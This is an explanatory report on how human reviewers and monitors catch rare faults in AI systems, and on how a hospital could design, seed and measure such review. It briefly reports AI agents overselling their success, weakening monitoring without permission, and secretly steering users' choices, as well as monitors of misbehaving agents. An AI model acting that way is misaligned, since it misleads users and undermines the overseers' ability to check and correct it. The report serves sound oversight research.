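Laboratory research on alarms suggests that people who oversee automated systems would miss rare faults. In 1995, Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to a warning the less often it was correct. James Bliss and colleagues found that many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct, so if three-quarters of a system's alarms are real, they answer about three-quarters of them.

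If the hospital's reviewer did the same and opened 10 of the 1,000 cases in a queue at random, they would find a genuine conflict in only about one queue in ten. A real reviewer should do much better because they can read a case before deciding whether to dismiss it, though they might well read each one more hastily.

For this reviewer, the positive predictive value of a flag (the share of flags that are genuine conflicts) equals the prevalence of genuine conflicts in the queue. Distrust of alarms and the low-prevalence effect should therefore lead to similar behaviour, and a better detector would help with both. If the detector raised half as many false flags and still caught 10 genuine conflicts, prevalence in the queue would rise from 1% to about 2%.

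### Silent defects in AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write Python functions with an AI coding agent. Each person did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, its code had an obvious error and failed the automatic checks. For the remaining task, its code had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The order of the three varied between people.

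Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before submitting the code, they could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

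Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They fixed the hardest defect 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

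Most participants checked the code. The table shows where their checks fell short in the 43 tasks in which they left the silent defect in place.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the defect | 5 |
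| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In about four in five of these tasks, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. This resembles the visual searches in which people missed most targets because they never looked at them. Unlike those searchers, these participants often believed they had looked. They rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. Seeing the results of that round did not reliably lower their confidence in the next.

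Two other measures, time spent and self-rated thoroughness, were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they fixed the defect (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49). The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough than others. A manager could therefore learn more from a rating that is low for that reviewer than from ranking reviewers by their averages.

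Participants may have done better in the second round because they had practised and had seen the results for their first three solutions. Some may also have become more suspicious. One said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but more of them recognised the defect. The researchers do not report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from greater suspicion and how much from better judgment.

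A visible failure might also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

There are further reasons for doubt. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before that round's visible failure. If a failure raised attention only briefly, the rate after an intervening correct task should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. The study's overall figures also imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, while the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would be 18% instead of 9%.

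The study does not test the effect of rarity, because its defects were common. A third of all tasks contained a silent defect, and another third contained an obvious one. Half of the tasks in which the agent's code initially passed the automatic checks were defective. Participants missed about 60% of silent defects even at this prevalence, which visual-search researchers would use for their common-target condition. Rarity might increase misses further, but these results do not show by how much. The tasks were also short exercises, and at least one participant put in less effort because the exercises seemed unimportant.

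### How often users approve an agent's actions

Records from a working product cover far more people, but they give less evidence of whether those people were right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its AI systems, including the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

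Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something seems wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's caution that some users may just have been adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. These figures don't measure whether experienced users interrupted at the right moments.

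Frequent approval requests can weaken oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure is little evidence of inattention by itself, because if one action in 1,000 were dangerous and users had no other reason to object, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

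Anthropic ran a more informative test, in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the blog of Hyrax, a software company. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hightower (2026) also reports the overall result and adds that an automatic classifier caught 89%.

The fall within a session looks like a vigilance decrement, even though a permission request stays on the screen until the user answers. If it is one, the hospital's reviewer may be more prone to it than the research on lasting signals suggests.

 

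However, neither account reports false alarms, so the drop could have occurred because reviewers needed stronger evidence before flagging a command, because their attention lapsed, or because they became less able to tell which commands to flag. The later commands may also have been harder to judge. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was comparing people with its own product.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That is plausible, but people can reject a harmless plan because they want something different, so the rejection rates for plans and requests do not measure the same thing.

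### Why checking may not seem worth the effort

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, offer an economic reason for people to check less as AI improves. They call it the human-AI contracting paradox. In a simplified example, checking an AI system's answer takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always reveals any error. The employer pays a bonus whenever the final answer is right.

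A reviewer who never checks still receives the bonus unless the AI system was wrong. Checking therefore increases the expected bonus only by the bonus multiplied by the error rate, and it is worthwhile only if

bonus ≥ cost of checking / error rate

If checking a case takes $1 worth of effort, the bonus for a correct final answer has to be $100 at an error rate of 1%, and $1,000 at 0.1%. The employer has to pay it on almost every case, since almost every final answer is right. Paying $100 only for each error caught would cost an average of $1 a case at a 1% error rate, but the employer would also have to know that the system's original answer was wrong.

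Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, the AI system is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which has a cost k(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The final answer is therefore right with probability

1 − p × [1 − q(e)]

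If the employer pays a bonus R for each right answer, the reviewer increases their effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

R × p × q′(e) = k′(e)

Here q′(e) and k′(e) are the rates at which the chance of a catch and the cost rise with effort. For example, if q(e) = e and k(e) = ½e², the reviewer's best effort is e = R × p. To get half the maximum effort, the bonus must be 50 at an error rate of 1% and 500 at 0.1%, although that effort costs the reviewer only 0.125.

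Yin, Su and Li show that if pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the average payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated bonuses may do better, but for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum payment still grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, that minimum rises by half, instead of tenfold as it does under proportional pay.

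The proofs assume pay cannot fall below zero. An employer who could fine reviewers $100 for each wrong answer would give them the same reason to check without paying a bonus on every case, but few people would accept such a job. The model also assumes reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas a nurse who reviews the hospital's messages presumably cares about patients too. The argument identifies a pressure on reviewers but does not predict how much a particular reviewer will check.

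According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the paradox could lead an organisation to delay adopting AI, use it without human checks, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The initiative recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes related work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, who raise the concern that giving AI too much authority can make people less motivated to do their own part.

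Yin and colleagues propose a solution similar to seeding, in which the employer makes the AI system give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and pays a bonus for correcting it. In the simple case above, effort then equals that share multiplied by the bonus, however accurate the system is on other tasks. With wrong answers planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the reviewer again makes half of the maximum effort, but the bonuses average only 0.25 a task. This assumes that reviewers cannot tell which errors the employer planted. Seeding might therefore help by rewarding effort, even if it doesn't make targets seem more common.

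### When checking is worth the time

Even a reviewer who cares about the outcome has to decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats this as a search problem. In his model, the time needed to find an error varies randomly around an average of t minutes. A missed error costs M minutes of later work, and a detected one costs F minutes to fix. Checking saves time overall only if the error rate is above

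t / (M − F)

With t = 5, M = 600 and F = 10, this threshold is 0.85%. When the error rate is above the threshold, the best checking time is t × ln(error rate / threshold), which is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and less than one minute at 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error. A better AI system would save the reviewer time but would not reduce the errors that get through until its error rate fell below the threshold.

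If 1% of cases contain a genuine conflict and looking for one takes five minutes on average, reading is worthwhile for the hospital when missing a conflict, compared with detecting it, does at least as much extra harm as losing 500 minutes of the reviewer's time. A missed emergency surely does that much harm. But the reviewer spends the five minutes, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a miss.

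Lijo tested how an AI reviewer makes this choice. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short financial briefs written by another AI model. Lijo had inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could check a brief completely by looking up nine lines in company accounts. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600 minutes).

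When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in about half, and at 10% or higher it always checked everything.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. With this false rate, the reviewer averaged 7.2 fewer lookups than with the true one, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs instead of none. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the writer's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

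All these misses happened because the reviewer had not looked at a line that would expose the error. Whenever it looked at such a line, it corrected the figure. But AI agents do not always use the evidence they have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. It judged that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before they failed, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

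Lijo's experiment tested one model that followed explicit weights for checks and misses, and he notes that it provides no direct evidence about people. It also cannot show whether AI reviewers have a low-prevalence effect of their own, because the briefs at a 2% error rate happened to contain no errors. But an AI reviewer with the same instructions would probably leave most cases in the hospital's queue unchecked if it were told that only 1% were genuine. The instructions would have to treat a miss as worse than losing 45 hours to make a 27-minute check worthwhile at that rate. The hospital could instead require the reviewer to open every record, whatever the expected rate.

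## How should review of rare conflicts between rules and judgment be set up and tested?

No published study appears to have measured how many genuine conflicts between rules and judgment human reviewers miss, or what share of the cases they receive are genuine. A hospital setting up this kind of review therefore has to rely on evidence from other jobs and on calculations that use assumed figures. On that basis, it should check facts to remove false conflicts, insert disguised test cases of every kind it can foresee, and have doubtful cases read a second time. It should then measure whether its reviewers find more conflicts.

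### What nobody has measured

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on AI oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap at the companies that build the most capable systems. These companies use automated monitors to watch their AI agents and pass some flagged activity to staff. Outside testers have planted faults to see what the monitors miss, but nobody has published a comparable test of the staff. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which ran some of the monitor tests and so has an interest in more testing, but OpenAI itself lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

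Anthropic reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. The trade news site SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and escalated about 1,000 to staff. Many of those escalations came from OpenAI's own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so they resembled seeded cases. Both companies were looking for misbehaving agents, not conflicts between a rule and a judgment, and the counts don't show what share of ordinary escalations were genuine.

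*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports natural rates for other problems. In a public set of real coding sessions, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. These are shares of all sessions, but the hospital needs the share of genuine conflicts among cases its system has already escalated.

Research on conflicts between principles doesn't provide that figure either. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. Twelve models then answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially in more than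 70,000 cases. The researchers built every request to force a choice, so that count doesn't measure how often such choices arise in ordinary use, and the 1% used below is an assumption.

### How the job differs from visual search

The hospital's reviewers read text at their own pace instead of searching images. Experts can also disagree about whether a conflict is genuine, which can make the right answer harder to establish than whether a bag contains a gun.

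Unlike most volunteers in search experiments, reviewers may also see the AI system's recommendation, and a wrong one can mislead them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring 86% of the time, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

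If the hospital's system labels nearly every case "probably false", reviewers have a reason beyond their own experience to expect a false conflict. The hospital could show them the message and the patient's record first, and reveal the system's recommendation only after they answer. Reviewers could then change their answers, and the hospital could log how often they did and in which direction.

The hospital should judge any such change by whether reviewers find more conflicts, not by whether they like the change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an AI agent's work from a record of its steps. People missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display made them more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate.

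### A queue of 10,000 cases a month

Suppose a large group of hospitals now uses the system, and it escalates 10,000 cases a month, of which 100 are genuine conflicts. Reading a case takes three minutes on average, so reading them all takes 500 hours. If five reviewers split the work evenly, each spends 100 hours a month reading 2,000 cases, 20 of them genuine conflicts.

Suppose also that reviewers catch 70% of genuine conflicts and wrongly flag 2% of the other cases. They find 70 conflicts, miss 30 and raise 198 false alarms, so 26% of the 268 cases they flag are genuine. The 70% hit rate matches those of the volunteers who searched for tools at 1% prevalence and of the Boston radiologists in their clinic. The 2% false-alarm rate is more of a guess, since those volunteers raised almost no false alarms and the radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases. The next table changes one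 assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Genuine conflicts missed | Cases flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 100 | 268 | 26% |
| Hit rate 50% | 50 of 100 | 248 | 20% |
| Hit rate 90% | 10 of 100 | 288 | 31% |
| False-alarm rate 0.5% | 30 of 100 | 120 | 59% |
| False-alarm rate 10% | 30 of 100 | 1,060 | 7% |
| Prevalence 0.1% | 3 of 10 | 207 | 3% |
| Prevalence 5% | 150 of 500 | 540 | 65% |

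The false-alarm rate largely determines how many flagged cases supervisors must decide. The hit rate determines how many conflicts the hospital misses, but it barely changes the number of flags because conflicts are rare. A supervisor who sees only flagged cases would hardly notice if the hit rate fell from 70% to 50%.

In practice, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise and fall together. If reviewers raised their hit rate to 90% only by accepting weaker evidence, their false-alarm rate would rise to nearly 10%. They would find 20 more conflicts and raise about 770 more false alarms, or about 38 for each extra conflict. Most of the measures below are meant to find those 20 conflicts with fewer false alarms.

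### Removing false conflicts first

The easiest way to raise prevalence is to stop false conflicts from reaching the reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates why this helps by comparing two imagined safeguards for a coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day to a person and one that escalates 500. The second nominally provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome because the person tires and starts to approve everything. The paper's results come from modelling, not from tests on people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly warns that spreading a fixed amount of attention over every case leaves less for each.

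But a filter can also discard genuine conflicts. Suppose software closes 80% of the false conflicts and, by mistake, 5% of the genuine ones. Reviewers receive 2,075 cases, of which 95 are genuine, so prevalence rises from 1% to 4.6%. If they still catch 70%, they find 66 or 67 conflicts instead of 70. For the filter to help, their hit rate has to rise above

old hit rate / (1 − share of genuine conflicts discarded)

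which is 0.70/0.95, or 74%. If the filter discarded 20% of genuine conflicts, the hit rate would have to exceed 87.5%. At 30%, even perfect reviewers could do no better than before.

The safest filters establish a fact that settles the case. Software can check whether the patient signed a consent form that covers the sender, or whether the "patient data" are only totals for a ward. A filter that closes cases because they resemble earlier false alarms is riskier, because an unusual emergency could resemble them too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division, in which automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people review those that are novel, uncertain, irreversible or high in impact. Disclosing a patient's record is irreversible, and refusing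 a paramedic may be too.

### How many seeds to insert

Seeded cases raise prevalence further. If the hospital adds s genuine seeds to a queue of N cases that already contains G genuine conflicts, the new prevalence is (G + s) / (N + s). Solving for the number of seeds needed to reach prevalence P gives:

s = (P × N − G) / (1 − P)

| Prevalence wanted | Seeds a month, all 10,000 cases | Seeds a month, 2,075 cases left after filtering |
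|---|---|---|
| 2% | 102 | none |
| 5% | 421 | 9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 125 |
| 50% | 9,800 | 1,885 |

Reaching 50% prevalence in the full queue would almost double the work and add less for the effort than the first 1,000 seeds. In the tool-search experiment, misses fell by 14 percentage points as prevalence rose from 1% to 10%, and by another 9 points from 10% to 50%. If seeds had the same effect on reviewers, each point would take about 70 of the first 1,000 seeds, but nearly 1,000 of the next 8,800. That assumption is very uncertain, because every target in the experiment was real. Still, 10% is a reasonable first aim, and filtering first would achieve it with an eighth of the effort.

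The calculation assumes that every seed is a genuine conflict. Some should be false, or reviewers will learn to flag any case they recognise as a test. If half were false, raising genuine conflicts to 10% of the unfiltered queue would take 2,250 seeds. The hospital doesn't need many false seeds to measure false alarms, though, because nearly all the unseeded cases are false and supervisors rule on every flag.

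### Seeds for contested judgments

A seed is useful only if the hospital knows the right answer, and written rules don't guarantee agreement. Zhang and colleagues gave three AI models OpenAI's published specification and asked whether other models' answers complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Fleiss' kappa removes:

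κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This implies they would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The judges were AI models and the requests were deliberately hard, so human experts might agree more often on ordinary cases.

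The hospital can avoid part of this problem by scoring reviewers only on their task, which is to decide whether a case needs a human decision. Two experts can agree that a case needs one while disagreeing about what the decision should be. If the paramedic's message were the seed, the right answer would be "genuine conflict", whether or not the experts would disclose the information. If the hospital scored reviewers on whether they would disclose it, the scores would mix missed conflicts with differences of opinion.

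Experts will still disagree about questions of degree, such as whether feeding a patient's cat is important enough to create a conflict with his privacy. Old cases are a good source of seeds because later events sometimes revealed the right answer. For candidates without a known answer, the hospital could ask a panel. Suppose five experts judge each candidate separately, and each is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least four of the five will agree on the right answer for 84% of candidates and on the wrong answer for only 0.2%. The hospital would leave out the other 16%.

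The disputed cases would probably be the most subtle ones. Leaving them out makes the seeded cases easier than the real queue, so the measured hit rate will be too high, as it is at airports when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of nearly empty bags. The hospital could use the disputed cases in unscored training discussions, where reviewers compare their reasons. This might also keep reviewers from gradually widening or narrowing the category without noticing.

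In Becker and colleagues' letter searches, seeds helped only with the kinds of target they contained, so the hospital needs a varied set. It might include medical emergencies, threats of violence, infections that endanger other people, and relatives of patients who cannot speak for themselves. Zhang and colleagues' method could help to write the seeds. They also made two slanted versions of each request, one favouring each value. One version of a hospital seed might stress the danger to the patient and the other his wish for secrecy, so that reviewers could not rely on a few alarming words.

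Some seeded cases should include a wrong recommendation from the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on known-wrong cases, and Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how often people override flawed proposals that testers plant. In the hospital, the system's summary might show consent when the form in the record has expired.

### Blind tests and feedback

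Pistillo and colleagues point out that seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because people may search more carefully when they know they are being tested. As a precedent, they cite American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories also hides the test itself from the analyst, by submitting a prepared sample as ordinary casework.

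The hospital could follow the same procedure. Someone outside the review team would write the message, create a matching patient record and send both through the normal channel at a plausible time. The reviewer would see the usual case number and sender details. A supervisor with a list of the tests would intercept any flag before staff acted on it, and the software would block any reply. Staff should know that blind tests take place but not which cases are tests. Urgent real cases should always go ahead of tests in the queue.

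Immediate feedback conflicts with blind testing because giving reviewers the answer right after a seed reveals that it was a seed. Epping and colleagues recommend separate sets, one to monitor performance at a realistic prevalence and one to give feedback, with whatever mix of cases best counteracts reviewers' bias. The hospital could use 100 of its 125 monthly seeds for immediate feedback and 25 as blind tests, withholding the blind test results from reviewers until the end of the quarter.

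Without the feedback set, reviewers of the filtered queue would hear about roughly 40 false alarms a month but none of the 28 or 29 conflicts they had dismissed. With a hit rate of 70%, the 100 feedback seeds would add about 30 corrections for misses, so reviewers would hear about both kinds of error at similar rates. This mix is closer to the balanced feedback that reduced misses in the labelling experiment, but no one has tested whether it would keep reviewers from becoming stricter.

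### Doubtful cases and second readings

A second reviewer finds more conflicts when either person can flag a case, but reading all 10,000 cases twice takes a lot of time. Filtering first makes a second reading practical by leaving fewer cases to review. The table is based on reviewers who each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, make errors independently, and do no better when filtering raises the prevalence of conflicts. It excludes the seeds.

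| Design | Readings a month | Genuine conflicts found (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no filter | 10,000 | 70 | 198 |
| One reviewer after the filter | 2,075 | 67 | 40 |
| Two reviewers after the filter, either can flag | 4,150 | 86 | 78 |
| Two reviewers, no filter, either can flag | 20,000 | 91 | 392 |

Two reviewers with the filter find 16 more conflicts than one reviewer without it, in less than half the readings. The real advantage would be smaller, because reviewers who tend to miss the same conflicts might find about 81 instead of 86, and the false conflicts that pass the filter are likely to be harder to recognise than those it removes.

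The hospital can save more by asking reviewers to choose among four answers: "clearly false", "probably false", "probably genuine" and "clearly genuine". Only "clearly false" would close a case, and a second reviewer would read every case marked "probably false".

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The assumed hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of 2.6 and a criterion of about 0.8. Suppose reviewers answer "probably false" when the evidence falls between 0 and that criterion. After the filter, about 175 cases a month would fall in this range, 19 of them genuine. If the second reviewer reads all 175 and recognises half of the genuine ones, the hospital finds nine or ten more conflicts, at about 18 extra readings per conflict. Reading the whole filtered queue a second time takes about 100 readings for each extra conflict.

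Giving doubtful cases a second reading only helps with conflicts that made the first reviewer hesitate. A reviewer who never opened the page with the decisive fact would probably answer "clearly false". The hospital might therefore read every case twice where a miss could kill someone, and elsewhere give a second reading only to doubtful cases.

Reviewers also need a reason to admit doubt. Epping and colleagues scored their labellers' probabilities with a form of the quadratic rule, which in its simplest version is:

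score = 1 − (answer − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a genuine conflict and 0 for a false one. A reviewer who believes there is a 20% chance that a seed is genuine expects to score 0.84 by answering 20%, 0.80 by answering 0% and 0.75 by answering 50%, so the honest answer has the highest expected score. The hospital could assign a percentage to each of its four answers and score the seeds this way. But the difference between 0.84 and 0.80 is small, and reviewers may not notice it unless someone explains the scoring rule.

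### Workload and urgent cases

The 30 to 40 minute sessions that Buser suggests for airports seem a sensible start. The hospital can check whether its own staff detect fewer of the planted cases late in a session than early on.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with different limits for different levels of risk. When the queue exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The hospital also should not rank staff by cases per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput.

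For the paramedic, a correct flag that comes two hours late is as bad as a miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a person, and from the person to a remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The hospital should time its seeded emergencies the same way and count a hit only if an answer would have reached the sender in time.

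### Measuring the hit rate

The number of seeds determines how precisely the hospital can estimate its hit rate. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance w on either side of a hit rate h, it needs approximately

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / w²

With h = 0.70 and w = 0.05, n is 323.

| Genuine seeds | Margin around a hit rate of 70% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 percentage points |
| 100 | ±9 |
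| 323 | ±5 |
| 2,017 | ±2 |

If all 125 monthly seeds are genuine, the team will take under three months to review the 323 needed to estimate its overall hit rate with a margin of 5 points. Each of the five reviewers sees 25 seeds a month, so an equally precise estimate for one reviewer would take 13 months. After two months, when each reviewer has seen 50 seeds, two reviewers' hit rates would have to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

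The hospital sends only 25 blind tests a month, so reaching 323 for the whole team takes 13 months. The blind tests are mainly a check on the feedback seeds. If reviewers catch 85% of the seeds but only 60% of the blind tests, they have probably learnt to recognise the seeds.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends dividing test cases by type and warns that a type with few cases gives a very uncertain result. If the 323 seeds are split equally among five kinds of conflict, each kind has about 65, and its measured catch rate has a margin of error of 11 points. That is precise enough to detect, for example, that reviewers catch 80% of emergencies but only 40% of threats of violence. The hospital should report each kind separately, because an average of 70% could hide that difference.

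Seeds placed directly in the queue test only the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest placing them across all of a system's activity to see how many get past both the software and the people. In the first section's example, the detector escalated 10 of 12 genuine conflicts. If the filter then keeps 95% of those and reviewers catch 70%, the whole process finds

10/12 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 55%

of genuine conflicts. The hospital would lose 45% of them, although it might describe its reviewers as catching 70%. To get 323 seeds to the reviewers by this route, it would have to send in about 408.

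### Re-reading dismissed cases

Seeds only test for kinds of conflict that someone thought of, so to find other kinds, someone has to re-read real cases that the reviewers dismissed. Without a filter, reviewers dismiss 9,732 cases a month, of which 30, or about 0.3%, are genuine conflicts.

At that rate, a small random sample usually contains few genuine conflicts, if any. A sample of 300 contains none about 39% of the time, and a sample of 500 about 21%. Finding none is also weak evidence that the dismissals contain few, because the true share could still be as high as roughly 3/n for a sample of n cases, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that is 1%, or 97 missed conflicts among the month's dismissals.

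A hospital that collects graded answers can find many more missed conflicts by taking most of its sample from doubtful cases. In the unfiltered queue, about 800 dismissals would be graded "probably false", including about 20 of the 30 missed conflicts. A random 400 of these would contain about ten conflicts, compared with one or two in 500 cases drawn from all dismissals. The auditor must then weight the results, because ten conflicts in half of the doubtful cases imply about 20 in all the doubtful cases, not in the whole queue. The hospital should still sample some confident dismissals and some cases that the filter closed, since either group could contain an unforeseen kind of conflict.

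Auditors face an even lower prevalence than reviewers, so they are likely to miss conflicts too. The hospital can mix the dismissed cases with ones that reviewers correctly flagged, and hide the reviewers' answers from the auditors. Adding the month's 70 confirmed conflicts to 500 random dismissals would raise prevalence from 0.3% to about 12.5%. Reid and colleagues also recommend judging past cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers caught under their normal load.

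If two people read the same cases separately, the overlap between them gives another estimate of the misses. Ecologists use this method to count animals. When one reviewer finds n₁ genuine conflicts, the other finds n₂, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two reviewers each find 70 conflicts and 49 of them are the same, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 91, so both missed about nine. The estimate is too low when both tend to miss the same subtle cases. If half the conflicts are obvious and half are subtle, as in the earlier example of shared blind spots, the overlap rises to about 55 and the estimated total falls to 89. The hospital should treat such an estimate as a minimum.

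### Warning signs

Reid and colleagues list figures that an organisation can track between formal tests, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many seeded errors they catch. Most of these figures have more than one explanation, so each needs a second check.

| Sign | Possible explanations | What to check |
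|---|---|---|
| Less time per case | Reviewers are skimming, or have learnt to recognise simple false conflicts | Hit rate on seeds, and whether reviewers opened the record |
| Fewer flags, and more of them genuine | Reviewers have become stricter, or the detector has improved | Hit rate on seeds |
| Feedback seeds caught far more often than blind ones | Reviewers recognise the seeds | Replace the seeds and compare again |
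| Almost no disagreement with the system | The system is right, or reviewers follow it without checking | Seeds with a wrong recommendation |
| One kind of conflict disappears | It has stopped occurring, or the software or reviewers miss it | Seeds of that kind, sent in as ordinary messages |
| The queue gets older | Too many cases for the staff | Time taken to answer seeded emergencies |

If reviewers find 70 genuine conflicts in an average month, chance alone would make the count vary between about 54 and 86 in most months. A fall to 40 would mean something had changed. If the hit rate on seeds stayed at 70%, genuine conflicts had probably become rarer, or the detector had stopped escalating them. If the hit rate had also dropped, the reviewers were missing more.

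Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for these checks, because the programmers who missed silent defects in AI-written code were almost as confident as those who fixed them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page (text current to 27 July 2026). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The hospital would have to establish whether the Act classes its own system as high-risk.

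None of this covers seeded cases, hit rates, workload limits or audits of dismissed cases. The article requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Experiments on the low-prevalence effect suggest that knowing about a bias only weakly protects against it. The effect is also different from automation bias, so a reviewer who knows all about relying too much on machines could still dismiss a genuine conflict because the last 200 cases were false alarms.

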